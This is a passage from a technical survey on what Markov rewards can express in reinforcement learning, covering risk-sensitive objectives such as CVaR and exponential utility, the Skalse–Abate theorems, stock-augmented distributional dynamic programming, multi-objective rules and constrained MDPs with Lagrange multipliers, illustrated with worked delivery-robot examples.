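- Expected utility is $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$, for a function $f$ that the designer chooses. If $f$ is increasing but flattens out, so that each extra unit of return adds less than the one before, the designer is averse to risk.
- A variance penalty gives $\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[(G-\mathbb{E}[G])^2]$ and $\lambda > 0$.
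- The probability of reaching a target $g$ is $P(G \ge g)$. This is also an expected utility, with $f$ equal to 1 from $g$ upwards and 0 below.
- The $\tau$-quantile is $q_\tau = \inf\{x : P(G \le x) \ge \tau\}$. For $\tau = 0.5$ it is the median.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is $\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau q_u\,du$, the average return in the worst fraction $\tau$ of runs. For $\tau = 1$ it equals the expected return.

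| Objective | Direct | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 8.18 | 8.10 |
| Expected utility, $f = \ln$ | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 7.96 | 8.10 |
| Probability of a return of at least 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Quantile, $\tau = 0.25$ | 7.29 | 8.10 |
| CVaR, $\tau = 0.25$ | 6.63 | 8.10 |

The two policies tie exactly under the logarithm because each step of delay lowers $\ln G$ by the same amount and both policies take two steps on average. Unlike the quantile, CVaR depends on how low the returns of the very worst runs are. If the worst eighth of Direct's runs had a return of 0, its 0.25-quantile would still be 7.29, but its CVaR would drop to about 3.6.

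The variance penalty also counts unusually good returns as risk. Suppose an agent gets nothing if a coin lands heads, and chooses between rewards of 9 and 10 if it lands tails. With $\lambda = 0.2$, choosing 9 scores $4.5 - 0.2 \times 20.25 = 0.45$ and choosing 10 scores $5 - 0.2 \times 25 = 0$. The agent therefore chooses the smaller reward, because doing so keeps its returns closer together.

### Why a Markov reward cannot bend the return

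Economists usually model risk aversion by applying a concave function to an outcome's value. A reward designer might hope to do the same by finding a second Markov reward whose return is $f(G)$. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible for the usual choices of $f$. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be Markov rewards with the same discount factor $\gamma \ge 0.5$, and suppose they rank all histories alike:

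$$G_1(h) \le G_1(h') \iff G_2(h) \le G_2(h').$$

Then there are numbers $a$ and $b > 0$ such that $G_1(h) = b\,G_2(h) + a$ for every history $h$. Histories here are all infinite sequences of state-action pairs, including those that a particular environment never produces.

The proof uses the same discounted counts of transitions as the occupancy measure, but for a single history. These counts have the same total for every history, so the return depends only on each transition's share of that total. If $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, a history made of two transitions, $x$ and $z$, can give $x$ any share from 0 to 1. When $\gamma = 0.5$, the steps have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so choosing the steps at which $x$ happens is like choosing the digits of a binary number. With a larger $\gamma$, the weights shrink more slowly, so there are still no gaps in the possible shares.

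Skalse and Abate finish the proof geometrically, but a shorter argument also works. Let $x$ have the highest reward under $R_1$ and $z$ the lowest, and let $y$ be any other transition. Some history made of $x$ and $z$ has the same return under $R_1$ as repeating $y$ forever. If $x$ has share $p$ in that history, then $R_1(y) = pR_1(x) + (1-p)R_1(z)$. The two histories must also have equal returns under $R_2$, so $R_2(y) = pR_2(x) + (1-p)R_2(z)$ with the same $p$. Every transition's reward therefore lies the same fraction of the way from lowest to highest under both reward functions, so the functions differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant.

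For example, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, receiving 1 once and then 0 forever gives the same return as receiving 0.5 forever, namely 1. If the middle reward rises to 0.6, the second return becomes 1.2 and the two are no longer equal.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs $\gamma \ge 0.5$, but it does need some lower limit on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, later rewards count so little that the first step at which two histories have different rewards determines which is better. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then rank all histories the same way as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, although no rescaling turns one set into the other. The restriction matters little in practice, where $\gamma$ is typically 0.9 or more.

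The theorem rules out the standard risk-averse utilities: the exponential $-e^{-\alpha G}$, the power function $G^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$, the logarithm $\ln G$, and the quadratic $G - \alpha G^2$ on the range where it increases. Each is increasing, so it ranks individual histories as $G$ does. The return of a Markov reward can do this only if it is a straight-line function of $G$, and all four utilities are curved. A risk-averse designer and a risk-neutral one agree about which of two certain runs is better and disagree only about gambles. A Markov reward that ranks the certain runs as they do must also rank gambles by expected $G$, as the risk-neutral designer does.

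Skalse and Abate point out an exception. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state and runs end in leaves with reward 0, a designer can construct a second reward whose return is any function $f$ of the original return $G$. Each state determines the history that led to it, so the designer can set the reward on the last transition to bring the return to $f(G)$. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because constructing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

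This objection is fair for a reward written by hand for one tree, but a designer can turn any environment into a tree by including the history so far in the state. If she only cares about a function of the return, she can add just the total reward so far to the state instead of the whole history. She can compute this total as the rewards arrive, without knowing any transition probabilities.

### A target that depends on an earlier result

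Suppose an agent receives a reward of 5 or 0, depending on a fair coin toss. It then chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. Its state at that point does not include the result of the toss. Rewards are not discounted, and the designer wants them to total at least 10.

If the agent always takes the sure 5, it succeeds when the coin gave 5, which happens with probability 0.5. If it always gambles, it succeeds when the gamble pays, also with probability 0.5. Choosing between the two options at random gives 0.5 again. An agent that remembers the coin's result can take the sure 5 after a 5 and gamble after a 0, and it succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

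The expected total is 7.5 under every policy, so the original rewards don't favor any of them. Other Markov rewards on the same states don't help either. The agent that remembers the coin succeeds with probability 0.75, one that does the exact opposite succeeds with probability 0.25, and one that ignores the coin and picks each option half the time succeeds with probability 0.5. All three have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected return under any Markov reward.

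Adding the running total to the state solves the problem. Choosing with a total of 5 and choosing with a total of 0 are now different states, and the designer can give a reward of 1 when the total first reaches 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 in both states, while the sure option is worth 1 when the total is 5 and 0 when it is 0. A stationary policy that picks the better option in each state has an expected return of 0.75, which is its probability of success.

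The same method works for the expected value of any utility function $f$ of an undiscounted total if the designer sets each step's reward to the change in $f$, $f(\text{new total}) - f(\text{old total})$.

Tracking the total reward enlarges the state space. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) considers whole-number rewards and objectives that penalise totals below a threshold $g$ but leave higher totals unchanged. Converting such a problem to one with ordinary rewards gives about $|S| \cdot \lceil g \rceil$ states, where $|S|$ is the original number. The total need not be tracked above $g$, because each further unit of reward adds the same amount. A threshold of a million could still make the problem a million times larger. An efficient method that always avoids this growth is unlikely to exist, because evaluating one such objective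 is PP-hard (at least as hard as any NP problem) even in a model without choices or cycles.

### What an agent can optimise without the running total

For some objectives the agent can ignore what it has already collected. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, work out which ones, for runs of a fixed length without discounting. They study dynamic programming, which starts from the last step and works backwards, choosing in each state the action with the best continuation. Their version keeps the full distribution of future returns for each state and time step, so it loses no information about the future. Even so, the only continuous objectives it always optimises correctly are the expected return, the exponential utility

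$$U_\lambda(G) = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda G}],$$

and objectives that rank distributions in the same way as one of these. A negative $\lambda$ makes the agent risk-averse.

They show that any such objective must satisfy independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom from the previous section. Adding the same amount to two returns also must not reverse the preference between them, because the reward already collected adds the same amount to every continuation. The target of 10 violates this second requirement. Before any reward has been collected, the gamble is better than the sure 5. If 5 is added to both, the choice is between a sure 10 and a gamble between 5 and 15, and the sure option is better.

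Independence and continuity together imply that the objective is an expected utility $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$. Suppose a fair gamble between 0 and $h$ is as good as a sure amount $\phi(h)$. The second property then requires that, for every $x$, a fair gamble between $x$ and $x+h$ be as good as a sure $x + \phi(h)$. Writing this as an equation in $f$ and differentiating twice with respect to $h$ at $h = 0$ gives $f''(x) = \beta f'(x)$ for some constant $\beta$, whose solutions are straight lines and exponentials.

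Exponentials work because $e^{\lambda(\text{past}+\text{future})} = e^{\lambda\,\text{past}} \cdot e^{\lambda\,\text{future}}$, so past rewards multiply the value of every option by the same positive number. They also fit the memoryless form of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. If $u(h) = 1 - e^{-\alpha G(h)}$, then putting a transition $x$ with reward $r(x)$ in front of $h$ gives

$$u(x \cdot h) = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha r(x)}\right) + e^{-\alpha r(x)}\,u(h).$$

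A Markov reward can therefore express exponential utility of the undiscounted total reward if the multiplier may vary between transitions. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because that result assumes a single fixed discount factor. When returns are discounted, dynamic programming can still optimise exponential utility, but the degree of risk aversion must change from step to step, so the best policy may depend on the time as well as the state.

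Evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one. Since the 1980s, researchers have known how to compute the variance of a given policy's return without tracking the running total. But Marthe and colleagues' independence condition rules out using dynamic programming without the running total to find the policy with the best variance-penalized score. In the choice between 9 and 10, committing to 9 scores higher when judged before the coin toss, but an agent working backwards compares a sure 9 with a sure 10 and picks 10.

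### Combining distributions with a running total

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running total to this kind of dynamic programming. They call the total the *stock*, and use a definition that Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011 for maximising CVaR. If the current stock is $c$ and the agent receives a reward $r$, the new stock is

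$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ puts past rewards on the same scale as future ones. If $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, the stock plus the future return, $c_t + G_t$, always equals $\gamma^{-t}(c_0 + G_0)$, a known multiple of the final result $c_0 + G_0$. If the designer sets the initial stock $c_0$ to $-g$, the final result is the amount by which the return exceeds the target $g$. A single trained agent can then pursue different targets, depending on its initial stock.

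An objective assigns a number to each distribution of $c_0 + G_0$. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method works under three conditions:

- Indifference to mixtures: if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it remains so when chance picks the start.
- Indifference to $\gamma$: multiplying two returns by $\gamma$ does not reverse the preference between them.
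- Lipschitz continuity: a small shift in the distribution changes its score by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the shift.

For runs of bounded length, the method needs only indifference to mixtures and to $\gamma$, and without either it can fail. For endless discounted runs, the proof also uses Lipschitz continuity, and whether that condition is necessary remains open. Expected utilities are always indifferent to mixtures. The other two conditions depend on $f$, as these examples with $x = c_0 + G_0$ show:

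| Expected utility | Where the method is guaranteed to work |
|---|---|
| Expected return, $f(x) = x$; closeness to a target, $-\lvert x\rvert$; smallest shortfall, $\min(x,0)$ | Bounded runs and endless discounted runs |
| Probability of exceeding a target, $f(x) = 1$ if $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise; squared distance, $-x^2$ | Bounded runs, discounted or not |
| Probability of exceeding a target by a fixed margin; exponential utility | Bounded runs without discounting |

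Planning one step at a time can fail when the objective is the probability of exceeding a target return and a run can last forever. Suppose an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait, and the objective is the probability of a positive return. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability, because a discounted reward is still positive. An agent that plans this way may therefore wait forever and receive nothing.

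Ávila Pires and colleagues also show when such an objective reduces to an ordinary reward on the larger state. It must be an expected utility and indifferent to $\gamma$, which for a continuous $f$ means that $f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha)f(0)$ for some constant $\alpha$. The reward is then

$$\alpha f(c') - f(c) + (1-\alpha)f(0),$$

with $\alpha$ as the discount factor. This also requires a Lipschitz $f$ for endless discounted runs, and rewards with finite averages for bounded ones. Without discounting, $\alpha = 1$ and the reward is just the change in $f$, as in the coin example.

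If an expected utility is not indifferent to $\gamma$, no reward on the state and stock can express it. This is still only a problem of memory, and in runs of bounded length, adding a clock to the state solves it. The designer can then use the time to convert the stock back into the discounted total so far, and give each change in $f$ as a reward without further discounting.

CVaR, by contrast, violates independence, so it isn't an expected utility. With $\tau = 0.5$, a sure 0 scores 0 and a fair gamble between −1 and 2 scores −1, so CVaR ranks the sure 0 higher. Now suppose that, whichever option is chosen, a fair coin toss decides whether to replace it with a sure 2. With the sure 0, the worst half of the outcomes are all 0, so the score is still 0. With the gamble, the outcome is −1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the worst half averages 0.5 and the ranking reverses.

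An agent can nevertheless find the policy with the highest CVaR, because

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_c \left(-c + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[\min(c+G,\,0)]\right).$$

For a fixed $c$, maximising the right-hand side over policies is an expected-utility problem with initial stock $c$. The agent solves this problem for every initial stock and then picks the best stock.

Dynamic programming with stored distributions can also optimise an objective that no reward on the larger state expresses. This objective gives a policy a score of 1 if its return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. It is indifferent to mixtures, so dynamic programming can optimise it for bounded runs without discounting. It isn't an expected utility, because a policy with a tiny chance of a negative return scores 0, the same as a policy whose return is certain to be negative.

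### Experiments with requested returns

To test the idea with neural networks, Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN, which adds the stock to the inputs of an existing deep reinforcement learning algorithm. In one experiment, the agent moved around a grid of sixteen cells, where one corner gave a reward of 2 and another a reward of −1. It had to end with a return as close as possible to a requested number. They trained it 30 times and ran each trained agent for 200 episodes for each requested number. In a harder experiment, they trained the agent 12 times and asked it to achieve particular discounted scores in the Atari game Pong.

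| Environment | Requested return | Average return | Average distance from request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 | 6.95 | 0.05 |
| Grid | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Grid | −2 | −1.85 | 0.15 |
| Grid | −8 | −7.87 | 0.13 |
| Pong | 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| Pong | 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| Pong | 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Pong | −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent did well on most requests, but Pong required changes to the setup. Ávila Pires and colleagues shortened the games from thirty minutes to twenty-five seconds because, with $\gamma = 0.997$ and fifteen actions per second, a point scored after a minute changes the discounted return by only 0.07. They also reused recorded play by recalculating it with different initial stocks, and could not reproduce the results without this step. They suspect that the agent missed the request for 4 because its training data contained too few examples of returns that high.

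Another grid tested risk-seeking behaviour, with the average of the best runs as the objective. The riskiest path led down through three cells, each of which gave a reward of 1.5 with probability 0.5. An agent that always followed this path would get a return of zero in one run out of eight, but DηN did so in only about 3% of runs. This low rate was a side effect of how DηN broke ties. Once it missed a reward, it could no longer reach the highest returns, so all actions looked equally good and it chose between them at random, which often led it to cells with guaranteed rewards.

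A further experiment by Ávila Pires and colleagues showed how much the method depends on accurate estimates. The agent had to finish quickly while keeping its losses within a limit. The best route took three steps whether the limit was 6 or 7, but the agent averaged 4.9 and 3.4 steps respectively. When the researchers made the penalty for exceeding the limit ten times larger, the averages rose to 6.5 and 6.0, although the best route did not change. They attribute this excess caution to small errors in the estimated returns, which the penalty magnifies.

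### Goals that need memory and goals that are not averages

Some goals cannot be expressed as Markov rewards simply because the state leaves out part of the past. This is true when the goal is to maximise the average of a number assigned to each whole history. Examples are the probability of reaching a target, the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities, and the deadline and "exclusive or" tasks from the previous section. If runs have bounded length, adding a sufficiently detailed record of the past to the state turns any such goal into an ordinary reward, but it increases the number of states.

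For other goals, the value of a run depends on what happens in other runs, so it can't be calculated from a record of that run alone. Under a variance penalty, a return of 9 adds nothing to the penalty if the average return is 9, but increases it if the average is 4.5. Quantiles, CVaR and limits on the probability of an event also depend on the whole distribution.

These goals may still pass the weakest standard from the first section, which only asks a reward to make the best policy optimal. The formula for CVaR shows this for one of them, and a similar formula works for the variance penalty:

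$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G) = \max_m \mathbb{E}\left[G - \lambda(G-m)^2\right].$$

With the right $m$, the policy that is best under the variance penalty also maximises an ordinary average, which a reward on a larger state can express. But the right $m$ is that policy's own expected return, which depends on the environment, so the designer has to search for it. The resulting reward may also rank the other policies differently than the variance penalty does.

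A designer may also want a particular distribution for its own sake. Suppose she wants returns of 0 and 1 to occur equally often, and scores a policy by how close its distribution is to this target. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 are equally far from the target, while a policy that chooses between them by a fair coin toss meets it exactly. Under any reward function, the expected value of this mixed policy is the average of the values of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. If the mixed policy is optimal, always getting 0 and always getting 1 are optimal too, even if the state records the full history.

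## Combining several objectives into one reward

The expected return of a mixed policy is an average of the returns of the policies it mixes, which also limits how a designer can combine several objectives. Csaba Szepesvári writes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that, more often than not, the problems we want to solve are easiest to specify with multiple objectives. For example, a hospital's delivery robot may have to serve two wards and avoid collisions. Its designer can write a separate reward for each objective, but she then needs a rule for deciding which combinations of returns are better. For most such rules, no single Markov reward ranks policies the same way.

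### Rules for comparing several returns

A multi-objective Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with $k$ rewards for each transition, $R_1, \dots, R_k$, instead of one. Each policy $\pi$ therefore has $k$ expected returns, $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi)$.

Suppose the returns are the numbers of deliveries to ward 1 and ward 2. Policy A makes 10 and 2 deliveries on average, policy B makes 6 and 5, and policy C makes 7 and 3. Five common rules rank them in five different ways:

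| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, here with equal weights | A (12), B (11), C (10) |
| Pareto: at least as good on every objective and better on one | No two of them comparable |
| Best worst case: the higher minimum wins | B (5), C (3), A (2) |
| Number of thresholds met, here 5 for ward 1 and 3 for ward 2 | B and C (2 each), A (1) |
| Most deliveries to ward 1, with at least 3 to ward 2 | C (7), B (6), A (misses the limit) |

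Skalse and Abate extend the last rule to rank policies that miss the limit too. Any policy that meets the limit ranks above any that misses it, and policies that miss it rank higher the closer they come. They also consider the lexicographic rule from the discussion of absolute priority.

The Pareto rule ranks few pairs of policies. It would rank a fourth policy with 6 and 2 deliveries below A, B and C, but it does not rank those three against each other. Any weighted sum with positive weights preserves all of the rule's rankings, so a single reward can express the rule in the sense that Abel and colleagues use for partial orderings. Rules that rank every pair of policies are harder to express with a single reward.

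### Applying a rule to each run or to the averages

A designer can apply a rule to the returns of each run and then average the results, or average the returns first and then apply the rule. Suppose one robot tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between two wards, then makes 10 deliveries to the chosen ward and none to the other. Another robot makes 4 deliveries to each ward every day.

| Best worst case | Coin-tossing robot | Even-handed robot |
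|---|---|---|
| Minimum in each run, then averaged | 0 | 4 |
| Minimum of the two averages | 5 | 4 |

The designer should apply the rule to each run if a single day without deliveries harms a ward, and to the averages if only the monthly totals matter.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective and call these two versions "inner" and "outer". They prove that inner rules can express exactly the same orderings of stationary policies as arbitrary scores on whole histories. A single reward is enough for this if the rule may be any function. The designer chooses a reward and discount factor that give every history a different return, so the return identifies the history. Inner rules are therefore goals that need memory, like the utilities of the return in the previous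 section.

Outer rules can express more when there are enough rewards. With one reward for each transition, the list of expected returns is the occupancy measure, and Subramani and colleagues prove that two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure only if they produce the same distribution of histories. Their transitions include the next state, so an environment with 10 states and 4 actions would need 400 rewards. The result doesn't extend to policies with memory. The coin-tossing robot and the memoryless robot from the first section have the same occupancy measure but different probabilities of visiting the charger first, so no outer rule can distinguish them if its rewards use the discount factor from that section.

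### When one reward can replace several

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 concerns outer rules. Suppose that some Markov reward $R$ ranks all policies exactly as the rule does, with the same states and discount factor. Then there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ such that the weighted sum

$$w_1R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_kR_k(s,a)$$

ranks them that way too. A designer who wants a single reward therefore only has to look for $k$ weights. If no weights work, no other Markov reward will work either.

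The proof again uses the fact that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. If two policies have the same $k$ expected returns, the rule ranks them equally, so $R$ must give them equal expected returns too. Now take a policy that chooses every action with positive probability. A small change to its occupancy measure, in any direction that the environment's dynamics allow, gives the occupancy measure of another policy. If the change leaves all of $J_1, \dots, J_k$ as they were, it must also leave the return from $R$ as it was. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that is zero whenever $k$ other linear functions are all zero is a weighted sum of those $k$ functions. Hence

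$$J(\pi) = w_1J_1(\pi) + \dots + w_kJ_k(\pi) + b,$$

where the constant $b$ doesn't affect the ranking. (Skalse and Abate's proof assumes that every policy's occupancy measure can change in all these directions. This is false for deterministic policies, which lie at the edge of the set, but the argument only needs one policy for which it is true.)

Even if we add memory to the state, the theorem still applies, because the original rewards are also defined on the larger state space. Weighted sums are again the only way to combine the rewards.

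Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group whose members each have a utility function over a finite set of outcomes. He assumed that the group also maximises an expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In reinforcement learning, the histories correspond to the outcomes and the separate rewards to the members. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't carry over directly, because there can be infinitely many histories and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them. In general, the theorem can fail under these conditions. Theorem 1 still holds because every expected return depends on the same finite list of occupancy numbers.

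In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that tossing a coin for something two people both want can be fairer than giving it to either of them. A weighted sum can't represent this judgement, but the best-worst-case rule, which maximizes the lowest expected return, can. If always serving ward 1 gives returns of 10 and 0, and always serving ward 2 gives 0 and 10, tossing a coin between them gives expected returns of 5 and 5. The rule ranks the coin toss above both alternatives, which no single reward can do.

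Skalse and Abate prove that each of the rules below escapes a weighted sum except in special cases:

| Rule | When a single reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Every reward that distinguishes policies ranks them in the same order or in exactly the reverse order |
| Best worst case | One objective has the lowest expected return under every policy |
| Number of thresholds met | For each threshold, either all policies meet it or none do |
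| One objective with a limit on another | All policies meet the limit, none do, or both rewards rank policies identically |

In most of these cases, the rule no longer needs to balance the objectives. If all policies meet the limit, for example, only the objective to be maximised matters. The entry for the best-worst-case rule leaves out an exception. Suppose $J_2 = 2J_1 - 5$ for every policy, and that $J_1$ ranges from 0 to 10. Neither return is lower for every policy, but the minimum of the two rises whenever $J_1$ does, so $R_1$ alone gives the right ranking.

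No Markov reward can reproduce an objective that counts how many thresholds a policy meets. As a policy changes gradually from missing a threshold to meeting it, its expected return under any Markov reward also changes gradually, but the count takes only a few values and has to jump between them.

Skalse and Abate also offer an intuition for these results. Under the best worst case rule, an agent may want to choose its next action according to which reward it has collected less of so far, while an expected sum of rewards always has a stationary optimal policy. This intuition explains inner rules well but is misleading for outer rules. Every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some stationary, possibly random, policy, so that stationary policy does equally well on every expected return.

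An agent can still learn from a rule that no single reward reproduces. If the rule maximises a smooth function $U(J_1, \dots, J_k)$, Skalse and Abate suggest increasing $U$ directly by following its gradient,

$$\nabla U = \sum_{i} \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla J_i.$$

At any moment, this is the gradient for a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change as the policy improves. The minimum isn't smooth, so they propose replacing it with an average that gives far more weight to low returns:

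$$\frac{\sum_i J_i\,e^{-\alpha J_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}}.$$

This is close to the minimum when $\alpha$ is large and close to the ordinary average when $\alpha$ is small. Skalse and Abate leave developing such methods to later work.

### A limit on collisions

Designers often maximise one objective subject to limits on others. A problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes each morning. On the slow route, it delivers 8 parcels and never collides with anything. On the fast route, it delivers 12 parcels on average, with a collision probability of 0.2. The designer wants the robot to deliver as many parcels as possible, but the probability of a collision must not exceed 0.1.

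If the robot takes the fast route with probability $q$, it delivers $8 + 4q$ parcels on average and collides with probability $0.2q$. The limit allows $q$ up to 0.5, so the best policy takes the fast route half the time and delivers 10 parcels on average.

Now suppose the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ parcels for each collision. The expected return is

$$8 + 4q - 0.2\lambda q = 8 + (4 - 0.2\lambda)\,q.$$

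| Fast route | Parcels | Collision risk | Return, $\lambda = 10$ | Return, $\lambda = 20$ | Return, $\lambda = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half the time | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Always | 12 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

With a penalty below 20, the robot should always take the fast route, and with a penalty above 20, it should never take it. At exactly 20, all values of $q$ are equally good. More elaborate rewards can't make a value of $q$ between 0 and 1 the only optimum either, because the expected return under any reward is $(1-q)$ times that of the slow route plus $q$ times that of the fast one. This is linear in $q$, so it is highest at $q=0$ or $q=1$ unless both routes have the same expected return.

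The right choice also depends on where the robot starts. Suppose it starts half its days in another building, where only the slow route is available. It can then take the fast route whenever it has the choice, because its overall collision risk is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. The best action is now different even though nothing has changed at the place where the robot makes the choice, which can't happen in an ordinary decision process.

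*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of goals that includes constrained problems. These goals are convex functions of how often a policy makes each transition, and the paper shows that rewards that don't change over time can't express them in general.

### What Lagrange multipliers can do

The usual way to train an agent under a limit is to adjust the penalty during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form. If $J_C$ is the expected cost and $d$ is the limit, the agent solves

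$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d).$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$, which tends to rise while the policy violates the limit and fall while it satisfies the limit.

This formula states the problem correctly. If $q$ is above 0.5, the minimum over $\lambda$ is minus infinity, because a larger penalty always lowers the score. If $q$ is at most 0.5, the minimum is the number of parcels. The best $q$ is therefore 0.5. But the formula works only because $\lambda$ depends on the policy, and once $\lambda$ is fixed, the agent again has a single reward.

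In the parcel problem, adjusting the multiplier finds the right exchange rate, but training doesn't settle on the right policy. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, and each round trains the robot until its policy is optimal for the current $\lambda$, then changes $\lambda$ by ten times the difference between the collision risk and 0.1. For the first twenty rounds the robot takes the fast route, at twice the permitted risk, and $\lambda$ rises by 1 each time. The robot switches to the slow route when $\lambda$ reaches 20.5, switches back when $\lambda$ falls to 19.5, and keeps alternating. Averaged over these later rounds, it takes the fast route half the time, as it should. But the policy from any one round either breaks the risk limit or delivers only 8 parcels.

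*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives its own simple example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the optimal policy. The paper's solution is to add the multipliers to the agent's state and keep updating them after training. A delivery robot using this method would take the fast route whenever $\lambda$ is below 20. After a collision $\lambda$ would rise sharply, and after each day without one it would fall a little. Since $\lambda$ stays near 20, the rises and falls must cancel in the long run, so the robot collides on one day in ten and takes the fast route on half its days.

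This suits a designer whose limit is a long-run quota. It's less suitable if the limit applies to each day separately, because the risk is 0.2 on every fast day and the robot has this information in advance. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that a policy exists that satisfies the constraints with probability 1, but *Saute RL* (2022) says it is unclear whether their algorithm trains one.

Multipliers also cause trouble when no policy can meet a constraint. In an experiment in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent had to obey the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. The multiplier kept growing until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept them bounded and prevented the collapse.

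### Indifference beyond a threshold

Scoring whole histories instead of single transitions does not avoid these problems for some goals (Subramani and colleagues, Proposition 3.8). Suppose the designer wants a certain history to occur with probability at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far above 0.5 the probability is. No assignment of scores to histories can express this goal, but an outer rule can, by giving a policy 1 if the probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

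For example, suppose the parcel robot's designer now cares only about the limit on collisions, so that all values of $q$ up to 0.5 are equally good and all higher values are worse. Under any score on histories, a policy's average score is a linear function of $q$. For all values up to 0.5 to score equally, the line must be flat there, which makes it flat everywhere. Always taking the fast route then scores the same as never taking it. More memory can't help, because a score on histories already takes the whole past into account.

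A designer may not need the reward to reproduce her whole ranking of policies. It may be enough for her if the agent that maximises the reward does as well as the best policy under her own rule. This is possible when her only objective is a threshold. A reward that penalises collisions and ignores parcels makes the slow route optimal, and the slow route meets the limit. In general, an agent that maximises the probability of an event will meet any threshold that some policy can meet. The only difference is that raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the expected reward, although the designer is indifferent between the two. This difference becomes a problem when she has a second objective, such as delivering parcels.

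The reply is weaker when there are two objectives. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 20 and adds a constant 2 to each day's reward. The highest expected return is then 10, which equals the most parcels the robot can deliver within the limit. But every policy achieves that return, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right one. For example, always taking the fast route gives $12 - 4 + 2 = 10$, with twice the permitted risk. With a penalty slightly above 20, the agent would reliably stay within the limit but deliver 8 parcels instead of 10, which some designers might accept.

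Whether a penalty works also depends on which policies are available. Suppose a third route delivers 10.5 parcels with a collision probability of 0.1. Taking it every day is then the best policy within the limit, and any penalty between 15 and 25 makes it the only optimal one. With only the original two routes, the designer could instead include the result of a coin toss in the state, reward the fast route after heads and penalise it after tails. This makes the correct policy uniquely optimal, but before writing the reward she has to work out that the policy should take the fast route half the time.

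### Acceptable policies and several thresholds

Several rewards with a threshold for each can do more than one reward when the task is a set of acceptable policies. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, counts a policy as feasible if $J_i(\pi) \ge c_i$ for every reward $R_i$. This is a constrained decision process without an objective to maximise. The rewards and thresholds express the task if every acceptable policy is feasible and no unacceptable one is. For finite sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies, Miura proves two conditions:

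- Some number of rewards with thresholds can express the task if and only if no unacceptable policy has an occupancy measure that is a weighted average of those of acceptable policies.
- A single reward with a threshold can express it if and only if no weighted average of acceptable occupancy measures equals a weighted average of unacceptable ones.

Each reward and its threshold restrict occupancy measures to one side of a hyperplane. If two policies meet every threshold, so does any policy whose occupancy measure is an average of theirs, which is why the first condition is necessary. When that condition holds, the designer can exclude each unacceptable policy with a separate reward and threshold, so she needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy. She may need far fewer, since one reward and threshold can exclude several policies.

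The single-reward condition describes Abel and colleagues' looser standard. The "exclusive or" task does not meet this condition because the two matching policies have the same average occupancy measure as the two mismatching ones.

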